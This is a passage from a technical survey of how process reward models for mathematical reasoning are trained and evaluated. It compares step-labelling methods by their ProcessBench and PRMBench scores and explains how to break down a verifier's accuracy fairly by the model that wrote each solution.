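The researchers' explanation is that a step is either correct or not, so a soft label below 1 on a sound step blurs the distinction the PRM should learn. If three of eight continuations succeed from a sound step on a hard problem, the step's hard label is 1, which is correct, but its soft label is 0.375, lower than many flawed steps on easy problems would get. Filtering removes many wrong hard labels, but a soft label still reflects the problem's difficulty even when both methods agree that the step is sound. Other labelling errors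 probably hid this difference in the unfiltered data. The researchers add that eight continuations give only a crude estimate of the share that succeed, and that running more may not be worthwhile.

The researchers recommend the most lenient threshold to developers who have to rely on Monte Carlo labels, because it did best in their sweep. It also suits consensus filtering, because the judge can reject some of the flawed steps that a lenient rule accepts. A stricter rule would mark more sound steps as wrong, and the researchers would have to discard the solution each time the judge accepted one of them.

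### Qwen2.5-Math-PRM

Zhang and colleagues released two Qwen2.5-Math-PRM models, with backbones of 7 billion and 72 billion parameters. Both combine hard labels with consensus filtering. She, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *R-PRM* that the smaller one was trained on 1.8 million examples. The table shows both models' results on ProcessBench, again with error accuracy and correct accuracy after the F1.

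| PRM | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 82.4 (72.0, 96.4) | 77.6 (68.0, 90.4) | 67.5 (55.7, 85.5) | 66.3 (55.2, 83.0) | 73.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 87.3 (78.7, 97.9) | 80.6 (74.2, 88.2) | 74.3 (67.9, 82.0) | 71.1 (64.8, 78.8) | 78.3 |

The smaller PRM scored 12 points higher than the judge that labelled its training data, a model ten times its size. It also beat GPT-4o (61.9) and the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview (71.5), both prompted as critic models, but OpenAI's o1-mini scored higher, at 87.9. Filtering helps explain how the PRM beat its judge, because the judge's labels counted only where they agreed with Monte Carlo labelling, which uses the known answer.

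Filtering does not explain the whole improvement, however. The PRM trained on the 860,000 filtered examples only matched the judge-labelled PRM, which scored 46.5, while the released 7-billion-parameter PRM scored 73.5 with the same backbone. The released model's training set was several times larger, and its recipe used more generators, including the two Qwen2.5-Math models whose solutions appear in ProcessBench. Zhang and colleagues did not test these changes separately. Extra data did not improve the PRM trained on unfiltered Monte Carlo labels, so it may help only when the labels are cleaner. But the overlap with some of the test generators may also have raised the score, so the 73.5 is weaker evidence of cross-model transfer than the 56.5 for PRM800K.

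### Right answers from flawed steps

ProcessBench includes 521 flawed solutions that end in the right answer, which are a good test of whether a PRM checks the reasoning or merely predicts the outcome. Zhang and colleagues measured how often each PRM located the error in these solutions, averaged over the four parts of the benchmark. The same backbone scored 3.8% when trained on *Math-Shepherd* data and 38.2% when trained on PRM800K. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM scored 53.9% with 7 billion parameters and 58.1% with 72 billion. Open-source PRMs from other developers scored between 9.7% and 27.8%.

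These averages give the seven solutions from GSM8K as much weight as the 259 from Omni-MATH. The 72-billion-parameter PRM located the error in only two of the seven GSM8K cases, which pulls down its average. Across all 521 solutions, it located 66% of the errors.

The published accuracies also let us calculate how each PRM did on flawed solutions with wrong answers. The table leaves out GSM8K and pools the other three parts, which contain 514 flawed solutions with right answers and 1,500 with wrong ones.

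| PRM | Errors located, right answer | Errors located, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen backbone, Math-Shepherd data | 3.7% | 11.5% |
| Qwen backbone, PRM800K | 33.3% | 38.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 55.8% | 60.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 66.1% | 69.5% |

All four PRMs located errors less often in solutions with a right answer than in those with a wrong one, perhaps because such errors tend to be subtler. The drop was slight for three of them, but the PRM trained on *Math-Shepherd* data located errors only a third as often, as one would expect if it had learned from its labels to accept steps that a completer can recover from. But its overall accuracy is so low that this can explain only part of its failure on hard problems.

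### Backbones outside the Qwen family

All four PRMs in the main comparison had a Qwen backbone that was already good at mathematics. Human labels might help less on a weaker backbone or one from another family. The closest things to a replication all change something besides the backbone.

One candidate is a PRM built on Llemma, an open mathematics model with 7 billion parameters. Its developers trained it on PRM800K, but only on problems from the three easiest of the five difficulty levels in MATH. She et al. measured its average F1 on ProcessBench at 38.4, which is 18 points below the Qwen backbone trained on PRM800K. On OlympiadBench, it located errors in 33.1% of flawed solutions, against 35.7% for the Qwen model, but it accepted only 25.1% of sound solutions, against 87.3%. A weaker backbone or the lack of hard problems in its training data could explain this.

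PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels scored lower still on ProcessBench. The released *Math-Shepherd* PRM, with its Mistral backbone, averaged 31.5. RLHFlow's two Llama-based PRMs averaged 28.4 when trained on Mistral's solutions and 26.6 when trained on DeepSeek's. This order agrees with Zhang and colleagues' result, although every comparison here changes both the backbone and the labels.

A second benchmark, *PRMBENCH*, gives a less favourable picture. Song, Su and colleagues (2025) took entirely correct solutions from PRM800K and had GPT-4o rewrite most of them to include particular kinds of error, such as circular reasoning or a missing condition. The benchmark has 6,216 test cases and labels for 83,456 steps. Its main measure, PRMScore, is a weighted sum of a PRM's F1 on sound steps and its F1 on flawed steps. People score 83.8 and random guessing scores 50.0.

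The Llemma PRM trained on PRM800K's human labels scored 52.0, barely better than guessing. Two other PRMs with the Llemma backbone scored 50.5 and 50.3, while RLHFlow's two Llama-based PRMs, trained on Monte Carlo labels, scored 54.4 and 54.2. Human labels therefore gave no visible advantage outside the Qwen family on this benchmark, even though the benchmark's solutions came from the same generator as the PRM's training data. That overlap may even have lowered the PRM's score, because Song and colleagues took correct solutions from both the training and test sets of PRM800K. A PRM trained on that data may have seen the original version of a test solution with every step marked as right.

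On PRMBench, the Qwen backbone trained on PRM800K scored 58.3 in She and colleagues' tests, better than the Llemma one. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM scored higher, 65.5 with 7 billion parameters and 68.2 with 72 billion, although its training solutions came from Qwen models and most of the benchmark's solutions descend from a GPT-4 model. On ProcessBench, by contrast, a PRM trained on GPT-4 solutions beat PRMs trained on Qwen solutions at judging mostly Qwen output. Both results suggest that training on solutions from the model being judged matters less than other features of the training data. The PRMBench result is weaker evidence, because the Qwen2.5-Math-PRM training set was about seven times larger and GPT-4o inserted the benchmark's errors.

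PRM800K's human labels can support a higher ProcessBench score than the plain PRM800K baseline's 56.5. In later work, She et al. prompted Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to write an analysis of each step and kept the analyses whose verdict matched the human label. They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, the same backbone as the baseline, to write such an analysis before judging a step. The trained model scored 65.2 on ProcessBench, and 70.4 after further training that rewarded analyses with correct verdicts.

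PRMs with Llama backbones exist for other kinds of labels. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2025) trains both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on labels from software that checks formal reasoning, but it does not compare human, judge and Monte Carlo labels.

*LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) compares two sources of labels under a single training recipe, though its backbone, Qwen3-4B, is again from the Qwen family. One version was trained on PRM800K and the other on mathematical proofs labelled by Lean, a program that checks formal proofs mechanically. Both write out their reasoning before labelling the steps. The PRM800K version scored 83.0 on ProcessBench against 74.9 for the Lean version, but the Lean version led by 4.1 to 14.4 points on the other four benchmarks. On PRMBench, which Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues scored by how often a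 model found the first error, training on PRM800K raised the result only from 42.5 to 43.3.

The advantage of human labels on ProcessBench may therefore be partly due to the benchmark's own labels, which also come from people reading ordinary solutions and marking the first error. The backbone matters at least as much. Before any training as a verifier, Qwen3-4B already scored 74.3 on ProcessBench, slightly more than Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B.

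## Newer ways of labelling steps and their scores

ProcessBench scores from different papers are a poor guide to which labels work best, because backbones differ so much in their starting ability. Retraining several methods on the same solutions gives much better evidence, and two groups have done this. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, retrained five earlier methods alongside their own on two backbones, one of them from the Llama family. Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, labelled the same 80,000 solutions in several ways and trained one Qwen backbone on each version.

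Two other groups tried to do without known answers. In *ScalePRM*, a judge checks each solution many times and the majority verdict becomes the label. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) uses no labels. Both groups mostly compared variants of their own method, so their scores are not comparable with the other groups' scores.

| Method | Who wrote the training solutions | Where the labels come from | Backbone | Training solutions |
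|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaned Monte Carlo labels (SCAN, re-run) | Models of 7 and 13 billion parameters | Completer: MetaMath-Llemma-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct or Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | About 445,000 |
| Contrastive labels | The same models | Answer probabilities from Qwen3-8B-Base | Qwen3-4B-Base | 80,000 |
| Final answers only | The same models | A check of the final answer | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct or Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 445,000 |
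| Repeated checking | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | Judge: Qwen3-32B, 16 checks per solution | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | About 63,000 |
| No labels | A GPT-4 model | Probabilities from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | PRM800K |

### Repairing Monte Carlo labels

Ding and colleagues, who measured how noisy Monte Carlo labels are, also proposed a way to clean them. Jia and colleagues re-ran this method, SCAN, on the *Math-Shepherd* data:

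1. The completer attempts each problem 16 times from the beginning. Its success rate is its confidence on that problem.
2. Monte Carlo labelling has already marked a first error in each flawed solution. The researchers go back to the two steps before it, because the true error may lie slightly earlier.
3. The completer continues the solution eight times from each of these steps.
4. The new label for a step combines its success rate with the completer's confidence on the problem.

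Ding and colleagues' cleaning rule is meant to keep the completer's weakness on a hard problem from counting against every step. In the re-run, it helped only a little. Average F1 rose from 27.8 with plain Monte Carlo labels to 29.1 with the Qwen backbone, and from 21.8 to 25.9 with the Llama backbone. Most of the gain came on GSM8K and MATH. On OlympiadBench, the Qwen-based PRM still located only 8.2% of errors. Ding and colleagues built their training data with one model as both generator and completer, so the re-run tests their cleaning rule but not the PRMs they published.

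Jia and colleagues trained their plain Monte Carlo model with the same backbone and data as Zhang and colleagues, who reported an average of 28.9. The two teams' training recipes therefore changed the average by only about one point, although the GSM8K scores differ by three.

### Labels from answer probabilities

Monte Carlo labelling is expensive because the completer has to write out every continuation. Lee and colleagues measure instead how much a step changes the probability that a model gives to the known answer. They do the same for plausible wrong answers and compare the two changes:

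1. They collect the known answer and four wrong ones. Most of the wrong answers come from the labelling model itself, and the rest come from small edits such as changing a sign.
2. They record the probability that the model gives to each answer after reading the question alone.
3. They add the step and record the probabilities again.
4. The step's reward is the rise in the log probability of the known answer, minus the average rise for the wrong answers.

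With A for the known answer, Ã₁ to Ã_M for the wrong ones, q for the question and sᵢ for the step:

$$r_i = \log\frac{p(A \mid q, s_i)}{p(A \mid q)} - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\log\frac{p(\tilde{A}_m \mid q, s_i)}{p(\tilde{A}_m \mid q)}$$

In the fraction problem, suppose, with made-up probabilities, that the model first assigns a probability of 0.2 to both the right answer, 14, and the wrong answer, 7. After the correct line 5x = 2(3x − 7), the probabilities become 0.6 and 0.1, so the reward is log 3 − log 0.5, or about 1.8. After the wrong line 5x = 6x − 7, they instead become 0.05 and 0.8, and the reward is about −2.8. The real method also averages over four wordings of the prompt.

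Lee and colleagues then rescale the rewards to between 0 and 1, with the median at 0.5. About half of the steps therefore get a label below 0.5, however many of them are correct. The labels rank steps against each other but do not mark them as right or wrong, so the PRM's threshold matters a lot. They chose the threshold that gave the best F1 on each benchmark, which probably raises all their scores somewhat.

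They compared their labels with plain Monte Carlo labels and with process advantage labels, an earlier method that adds a second model's change in success rate from one step to the next. Another training set used Monte Carlo labels for the first step and contrastive labels after it, because early steps gave noisy rewards. A control replaced those later labels with random numbers. All the PRMs in the table share a backbone and were trained on the same solutions.

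| Labels | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average F1 | PRMScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 35.2 | 38.8 | 17.9 | 18.9 | 27.7 | 38.8 |
| Process advantage | 51.8 | 43.8 | 27.6 | 23.1 | 36.6 | 49.6 |
| Contrastive | 49.4 | 39.6 | 24.5 | 24.8 | 34.6 | 58.8 |
| Monte Carlo for the first step, then contrastive | 52.0 | 40.8 | 28.7 | 25.6 | 36.8 | 60.7 |
| Monte Carlo for the first step, then random | 21.7 | 24.9 | 12.2 | 15.9 | 18.7 | 23.2 |

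Contrastive labels scored about 7 points higher than Monte Carlo labels on ProcessBench, although Qwen3-8B-Base produced both. How researchers use a labelling model can therefore matter as much as which model they use. Contrastive labelling also took 16% as long as Monte Carlo labelling and generated 2% as many tokens.

Process advantage labels did about as well as the best contrastive version on ProcessBench. Both reward a step for improving the chance of success, whereas a Monte Carlo label measures that chance itself. This fits Nikulkov's Fibonacci example, where the change in the score was more informative than its level. However, process advantage labels also use an extra model and more continuations, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of this difference.

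On PRMBench, the Monte Carlo PRM scored well below random guessing, while the mixed contrastive PRM reached 60.7, still short of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM.

Both halves of the contrastive reward were necessary. In the ablation, the PRM averaged 39.5 on ProcessBench with the full reward, 24.7 with only the wrong answers, and 15.5 with only the known answer. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model can raise the probability of the right answer after almost any step, including a misleading one. The full method scored 34.6 in the main comparison, about five points lower than in the ablation, so the smaller differences in the table may not mean much.

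Lee and colleagues' score of 27.7 for plain Monte Carlo labels is almost the same as the 27.8 that Jia and colleagues obtained, but the agreement is partly a coincidence. Lee and colleagues used a smaller backbone and relabelled the solutions with a Qwen completer. Their PRM scored much lower on GSM8K (35.2 against 59.2) and much higher on Omni-MATH (18.9 against 8.1).

Contrastive labels still depend on the model that supplies the probabilities. If that model cannot solve a problem, a step will hardly shift its answers in any meaningful direction. Lee and colleagues left out extremely difficult problems because all the rewards for steps in those problems fell to zero. They took every contrastive label from one Qwen model, so nobody knows how much the labels would change with a model from another family.

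### Labels from final answers alone

Jia and colleagues train a PRM without using a completer or judge to label steps. Their only labels are whether each *Math-Shepherd* solution reached the right answer, and the PRM has to learn which steps are wrong. They treat a solution as right only if every step is right. This is multiple instance learning, in which a model gets one label for a whole group of items and has to find the items responsible for it.

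The researchers' PRM estimates the probability pₜ that each partial solution contains an error. During training, they combine these probabilities into one prediction for the whole solution and compare it with the result of the answer check.

The first attempt took the highest probability as the prediction. It failed because the complete solution contains all the earlier steps, so the PRM could predict the outcome at the last step and ignore the rest, in effect becoming an outcome reward model. In wrong solutions, it gave early steps probabilities near zero and the last step a high one. Its F1 on the MATH part of ProcessBench rose at first and then collapsed.

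The researchers therefore used a weighted sum in which more suspect steps count for more:

$$\hat{p} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t\, p_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{p_t/\alpha}}{\sum_{j=1}^{T} e^{p_j/\alpha}}$$

The temperature α controls how strongly the weight concentrates on the most suspect steps. The weighted sum is close to the maximum step probability when α is very small and close to the plain average when α is very large. For example, if a PRM gives four steps the error probabilities 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, their average is 0.48 and their maximum is 0.9. The weighted sum is 0.61 at α = 1 and 0.85 at α = 0.2.

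The main experiments used α = 1, which is closer to averaging than to the weakest-link rule. No step can then have more than 2.7 times the weight of another, compared with 148 times at α = 0.2. For a five-step solution with an error only in the last step, a perfect PRM would output 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1. At α = 1 the weighted sum of these outputs is only 0.40, although the solution is wrong, so training would push up the error probabilities of the four correct steps. At α = 0.2 the sum is 0.97.

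Jia and colleagues prove that the true step labels give the lowest expected loss, but only when α is small enough. In practice, a very small α leaves most flawed steps with almost no training signal. As they raised α, scores fell on GSM8K and rose on the two olympiad sets.

They also treat the weights as fixed numbers when they update the PRM, because otherwise an early wrong guess about which step to blame would reinforce itself. In a test on PRM800K solutions, this change raised the average F1 from 62.5 to 64.3.

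The next table compares the method with the five that the researchers retrained. OmegaPRM collects solutions with a tree search and labels them by Monte Carlo continuation. PQM trains the PRM to rank steps by their chance of success and needs an estimate of where the first error is. ImplicitPRM learns only from final answers, and its score for a step depends on how much training has changed the probability of the text.

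| Backbone | Method | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Monte Carlo | 38.8 | 22.7 | 14.5 | 11.4 | 21.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | SCAN | 47.6 | 27.6 | 16.2 | 12.2 | 25.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | OmegaPRM | 38.7 | 30.1 | 18.2 | 14.1 | 25.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | PQM | 34.4 | 38.3 | 20.2 | 27.9 | 30.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | ImplicitPRM | 54.8 | 34.1 | 22.2 | 12.4 | 30.9 |
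| Llama-3.2-3B | Weakest link | 48.4 | 42.1 | 30.3 | 29.4 | 37.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Monte Carlo | 59.2 | 31.1 | 12.7 | 8.1 | 27.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | SCAN | 60.6 | 33.9 | 15.0 | 6.8 | 29.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | OmegaPRM | 44.8 | 37.1 | 22.9 | 18.4 | 30.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | PQM | 55.7 | 43.9 | 28.5 | 24.5 | 38.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | ImplicitPRM | 45.2 | 36.3 | 23.5 | 25.1 | 32.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Weakest link | 65.7 | 48.7 | 26.2 | 19.9 | 40.2 |

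The weakest-link method has the highest average on both backbones, and plain Monte Carlo labels have the lowest. The weakest-link method's lead is less secure on the Qwen backbone, because the researchers chose α = 1 after it gave that backbone the best F1 on the MATH part of ProcessBench. They also used the MATH part to set thresholds for OmegaPRM, PQM and ImplicitPRM. Over the other three parts, the weakest-link PRM averages 37.3 and PQM 36.2, though PQM is ahead on both olympiad sets. On the Llama backbone, where the researchers did not tune α, the weakest-link PRM averages 36.0 over the same three parts, and the next-best method, ImplicitPRM, averages 29.8.

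The backbone also changed the kind of mistakes the PRM made. On OlympiadBench, the Llama-based weakest-link PRM located 23.4% of errors but accepted only 42.8% of sound solutions. The Qwen-based one located 15.4% and accepted 86.1%. Both PRMs used the same training solutions and labels, so this difference comes from the backbone, although α = 1 may suit one backbone better.

Labels based only on the final answer don't depend on a completer, so they can't inherit its weaknesses. However, the model that generates the training solutions still affects what the PRM can learn. The researchers' proof assumes that a sound partial solution found in wrong solutions also appears reasonably often in right ones. If the generator never solves a problem, its sound partial solutions appear only in solutions labelled wrong, and that problem's labels don't distinguish them from flawed ones. The PRM would have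 to learn the difference from other problems.

Flawed solutions with right answers cause a different problem, because all their steps are labelled as sound. Jia and colleagues trained on 30,000 PRM800K solutions, half of them containing an error, and replaced up to 20% of the sound solutions with flawed ones still labelled as sound. The average F1 fell only from 64.3 to 62.0. By Zheng and colleagues' count, the share of flawed solutions among those with right answers is within the tested range for MATH but well above it for the two olympiad sets.

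In one experiment, a PRM learned only whether human labellers had found an error anywhere in a solution. With a Qwen3-4B backbone and α = 0.2, it scored 78.1 on GSM8K, 69.2 on MATH, 57.2 on OlympiadBench and 52.8 on Omni-MATH, an average of 64.3. A PRM trained on the full step labels of the same solutions did about as well.

Zhang and colleagues' comparison did not determine whether PRM800K's advantage comes from its solutions or its step labels. The exact positions of the errors seem to add little, so the advantage may come from the solutions or from knowing reliably which of them contain an error.

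The method fell a little further behind outside mathematics. On worked answers in 14 subjects, including law, physics and health, its F1 was 46.0, against 49.5 for a PRM trained on step labels.

### Repeated checking by a judge

The judge in *ScalePRM* is given a problem and a solution but no reference answer. For the training data, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct wrote eight solutions to each of 8,000 problems, and Qwen3-32B checked every solution 16 times. The majority verdict on each step became its label, and one of the checks that agreed with the majority at every step became the training example.

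One variant of the method used a single check, another had the judge criticise and revise its own check, and a third took the vote only on the final verdict. The last column of the table shows scores for PRMs that write out their reasoning before each verdict. The other scores are for PRMs that give verdicts directly.

| How the judge labelled the data | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average F1 | Average F1, reasoning first |
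|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 67.0 | 65.5 | 61.2 | 62.0 | 63.9 | 59.8 |
| One check, then revision | 68.0 | 67.2 | 62.4 | 65.5 | 65.8 | 62.1 |
| Vote on the final verdict | 68.3 | 68.0 | 66.6 | 63.3 | 66.6 | 65.0 |
| Vote on the final verdict, then revision | 70.2 | 68.7 | 63.4 | 65.2 | 66.9 | 63.7 |
| Vote on every step | 72.0 | 67.9 | 64.5 | 65.7 | 67.5 | 65.7 |
| Check with the reference answer | 70.2 | 67.4 | 63.7 | 64.1 | 66.4 | 63.2 |

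The scores fall much less between easy and hard problems than those of the Monte Carlo PRMs. Even a single check gave 62.0 on Omni-MATH. The judge does not have to finish someone else's partial solution, so difficulty may affect its labels less than those of a model that does.

Voting removes only the mistakes that vary from one check to the next. The researchers' hand check suggests that a single pass is right 76% of the time. If the 16 checks were independent and each had that chance of being right on any step, the majority would be right about 98% of the time, instead of the measured 89%. Some of the remaining disagreements may be human errors, but most are probably mistakes the judge makes repeatedly. More votes would not correct those, but a judge from another model family might not make them.

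The researchers also replaced the judge with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, so one model wrote the solutions, checked them and served as the PRM's backbone. One check gave an average F1 of 61.8, and voting on every step gave 65.1. The same model averages 52.2 when prompted as a critic, so training on its own majority verdicts added about 13 points. This removes the need for a stronger judge, but the PRM then depends entirely on one model's judgments of which steps are sound.

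The 67.5 is the highest score among the methods in this section but not among PRMs generally, since *LeanPRM* reached 83.0 with human labels.

### Reasoning before the verdict

Some PRMs, such as She and colleagues' *R-PRM*, write an analysis of a step before judging it. *R-PRM* did better than an ordinary PRM with the same backbone.

*ScalePRM* found the opposite. On each of the six training sets, the PRM that wrote out its reasoning scored 1.6 to 4.1 points lower on ProcessBench than the one that gave direct verdicts. The comparison is fair because the backbone, problems and solutions were the same. An important difference from She and colleagues' comparison is that their baseline output a numerical score, whereas the direct PRMs here write their verdicts as text, one step after another.

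An untrained model that reasons in writing can still judge steps better than a PRM built from it. Jia and colleagues built a PRM by replacing the output layer of Qwen3-4B with a small classifier. The trained PRM averaged 64.3, ten points below the untrained model's score in Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues' tests. Differences in prompting and training could account for some of this gap.

PRMs that write out their reasoning still need labels from humans or another model. *R-PRM* relied on human labels. In *ScalePRM*, a Qwen judge supplied both the reasoning and the verdicts, so the PRM could pick up tendencies peculiar to that judge from both.

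### Training without labels

Gadetsky and colleagues start from the probabilities that a general language model gives to the marks "+" and "−" after each step. They use Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct both to supply these probabilities and as the backbone. For a solution whose first error might lie at step j, the score adds up the log probabilities of a "+" after every earlier step and a "−" after step j:

$$S(j) = \log p_j^{-} + \sum_{t<j} \log p_t^{+}$$

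If the model gives "+" a probability of 0.9 after each of the first two steps and 0.2 after the third, an error at step 3 scores −0.43 and no error in any step scores −1.82. An error at step 3 is therefore more plausible than no error.

A model can judge each solution this way with no training at all. The researchers' main addition is to score about 13 solutions together:

1. The PRM proposes an error position for each solution in the group.
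2. The language model reads the solutions one after another, with "+" and "−" marks that match the proposals. The earlier ones act as examples for the later ones.
3. The average score over the group becomes the reward.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the PRM to propose positions with higher rewards. A bonus for uncertain predictions stops it from settling on one answer too soon.

The group score could become very high if every solution got the same verdict, so the researchers subtracted a penalty when too many solutions in a group were judged to have either no error or an error in the first step. Training took about 5.5 hours on eight GPUs, compared with 4.25 hours for an ordinary PRM trained on the human labels. The trained PRM judges each solution separately.

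| | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, one solution at a time | 49.8 | 42.8 | 29.4 | 26.6 |
| PRM trained without labels | 58.3 | 52.6 | 42.7 | 39.8 |

The average rises from about 37 to about 48, with the biggest gains on the hardest problems. The untrained baseline is weak, though, because its prompt forbids any explanation. *ScalePRM* reports an average of 52.2 for the same Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct used as a critic, so the new PRM still scores below the model it was trained from when that model works as a critic. The PRM needs only one pass over a solution, so it uses less compute than a critic that writes out its analysis.

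Of these methods, this one depends most heavily on a single model, because Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct supplies the only training signal. If that model consistently accepts a certain kind of error, the reward will favour PRMs that accept it too. Gadetsky and colleagues suggest using a stronger scoring model with a smaller backbone, which would separate the roles of scorer and backbone.

FreePRM, a 2025 method, also needs no existing step labels but still needs known answers, according to Gadetsky and colleagues. It derives step labels from an outcome reward model, which has to learn from final answers.

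### Solutions from other model families

All four groups tested their PRMs on ProcessBench, where Qwen and Llama models wrote the solutions. The PRMs trained on *Math-Shepherd* or PRM800K solutions were therefore judging solutions from models that had not supplied their training data. The PRMs in *ScalePRM* learned from Qwen solutions, and Qwen models wrote most of the benchmark. All four groups report scores by problem set, and each set mixes Qwen and Llama solutions, so a PRM could do badly on Llama's solutions and still have a good average.

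Gadetsky and colleagues come closest to comparing familiar and unfamiliar solutions. They tested their PRM on both ProcessBench and PRM800K, whose GPT-4 solutions it had trained on. It scored an F1 of 43 on PRM800K and 53 on the MATH part of ProcessBench, although both sets contain MATH problems. PRM800K solutions are probably harder to judge, because Lightman and colleagues chose many of them for their convincing mistakes. The untrained model shows a similar gap, with 34 on PRM800K and 43 on MATH.

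The gains from training are therefore more informative than the scores. Training added 9 points on the solutions the PRM had trained on and 10 points on MATH solutions by Qwen and Llama models. If the PRM had mainly learned features of GPT-4's writing, the first gain should have been clearly larger. The evidence covers only one PRM, which used neither human nor Monte Carlo labels, and ProcessBench re-splits steps, which hides some differences in layout.

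Few groups have varied the backbone's family. Jia and colleagues did, using Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The formal-verification project also trained a Llama backbone, and its labels, like those from the final-answer check, don't depend on a model's judgement of a step. When Jia and colleagues switched backbones, the middle of their ranking of the six methods changed, with SCAN ahead of OmegaPRM on Llama but behind it on Qwen. A ranking from a single Qwen backbone, such as Lee and colleagues', may therefore not hold for a Llama one when the gaps are only a few points.

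## Accuracy by the model that wrote the solution

PRMs probably miss more errors when a stronger model wrote the solution. The evidence is indirect, because nobody appears to have published a PRM's accuracy separately for each model that wrote the test solutions. ProcessBench includes the name of the model that wrote each solution, but Zheng and colleagues report PRM scores only by problem set. The full results tables in later papers, including *FreePRM* (2025) and Nikulkov's, are also split only by problem set.

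The dataset is public, so anyone who runs a PRM on it can sort the verdicts by generator. The simplest method, calculating the share of correct verdicts for each generator, gives misleading results.

### Why a raw breakdown misleads

Suppose a share f of a generator's solutions are flawed. A PRM with error accuracy e and correct accuracy c then gives the correct verdict this often:

$$A = f e + (1 - f)\,c$$

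Most PRMs accept error-free solutions far more reliably than they locate errors, so their accuracy (A) falls as the share of solutions with errors rises. That share differs between the models that wrote the solutions because Zheng and colleagues balanced correct and incorrect final answers within each problem set, but not for each model.

On Omni-MATH, the PRM trained on PRM800K has an error accuracy of 29.8% and a correct accuracy of 86.3%. The table applies both figures to every generator, on the assumption that the PRM judges them all equally well. The last column gives the approximate 95% margin of error for the correct accuracy that an experiment would measure on each generator's solutions.

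| Generator | Flawed | Sound | Correct verdicts | Margin on correct accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 103 | 19 | 38.6% | ±15 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 131 | 31 | 40.6% | ±12 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 103 | 29 | 42.2% | ±13 |
| Qwen2-72B | 71 | 25 | 44.5% | ±13 |
| Qwen2-7B | 96 | 35 | 44.9% | ±11 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 92 | 35 | 45.4% | ±11 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75 | 29 | 45.6% | ±13 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 88 | 38 | 46.8% | ±11 |

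Accuracy is lowest on solutions from the two Llama models, and it is 8 points lower for Llama-3.1-70B than for Qwen2.5-72B. By family, it is 39.7% for Llama and 44.9% for Qwen. The gap reflects Llama-3.1-70B's larger share of flawed solutions (84%, against 70% for Qwen2.5-72B), not a transfer effect in which a PRM with a Qwen backbone is less accurate on Llama's solutions.

The gap reverses for a verifier that flags errors too often. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, prompted as a critic, locates 32.0% of the errors on Omni-MATH but accepts only 0.8% of the sound solutions. Under the same assumption, it would give the correct verdict on 27.1% of Llama-3.1-70B's solutions and 22.6% of Qwen2.5-72B's.

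Pooling the four problem sets also distorts the comparison between models. Zheng and colleagues left the weaker models out of the two olympiad sets, and a bug kept Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B out of MATH. Qwen2.5-1.5B therefore wrote solutions only to the easier problems, while nearly all of Qwen2.5-72B's flawed solutions are to olympiad problems. If the PRM had its usual error accuracy on each set whichever model wrote the solutions, it would locate 50.6% of Qwen2.5-1.5B's errors and 32.6% of Qwen2.5-72B's, an 18-point gap due entirely to the choice of problems.

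### A fair comparison

A fair comparison uses one problem set at a time and separates error accuracy from correct accuracy. ProcessBench F1 is also fair to compare, because it combines the two accuracies without weighting them by how many solutions are correct or contain errors.

All of these measures need margins of error. For an accuracy p measured on n solutions, the approximate 95% margin is

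$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With only 19 sound solutions from Llama-3.1-70B, a measured correct accuracy of 86.3% is uncertain by about 15 points either way. With 103 flawed solutions, error accuracy is uncertain by only about 9 points, but this affects the F1 more. Varying correct accuracy across its margin moves the F1 between about 42 and 46, while varying error accuracy moves it between about 34 and 53. A comparison of single generators on one problem set could therefore detect only large differences.

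Comparing model families gives more precise results. On Omni-MATH, the Llama models wrote 234 of the flawed solutions and the Qwen models 525, so the difference in error accuracy has a margin of error of about 7 points. Measuring the difference on each of the four sets and averaging the results would reduce the margin to about 5 points, so ProcessBench is large enough to detect a moderate family effect but not a small one.

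Even a clear gap in accuracy would not prove a transfer problem, because one model family's errors may be harder for any verifier to find. An experimenter could check this by giving the same solutions to a critic model or to a PRM trained on other solutions. If all the verifiers do worse on the same generator's solutions, those solutions are probably harder to judge.

### Long solutions from reasoning models

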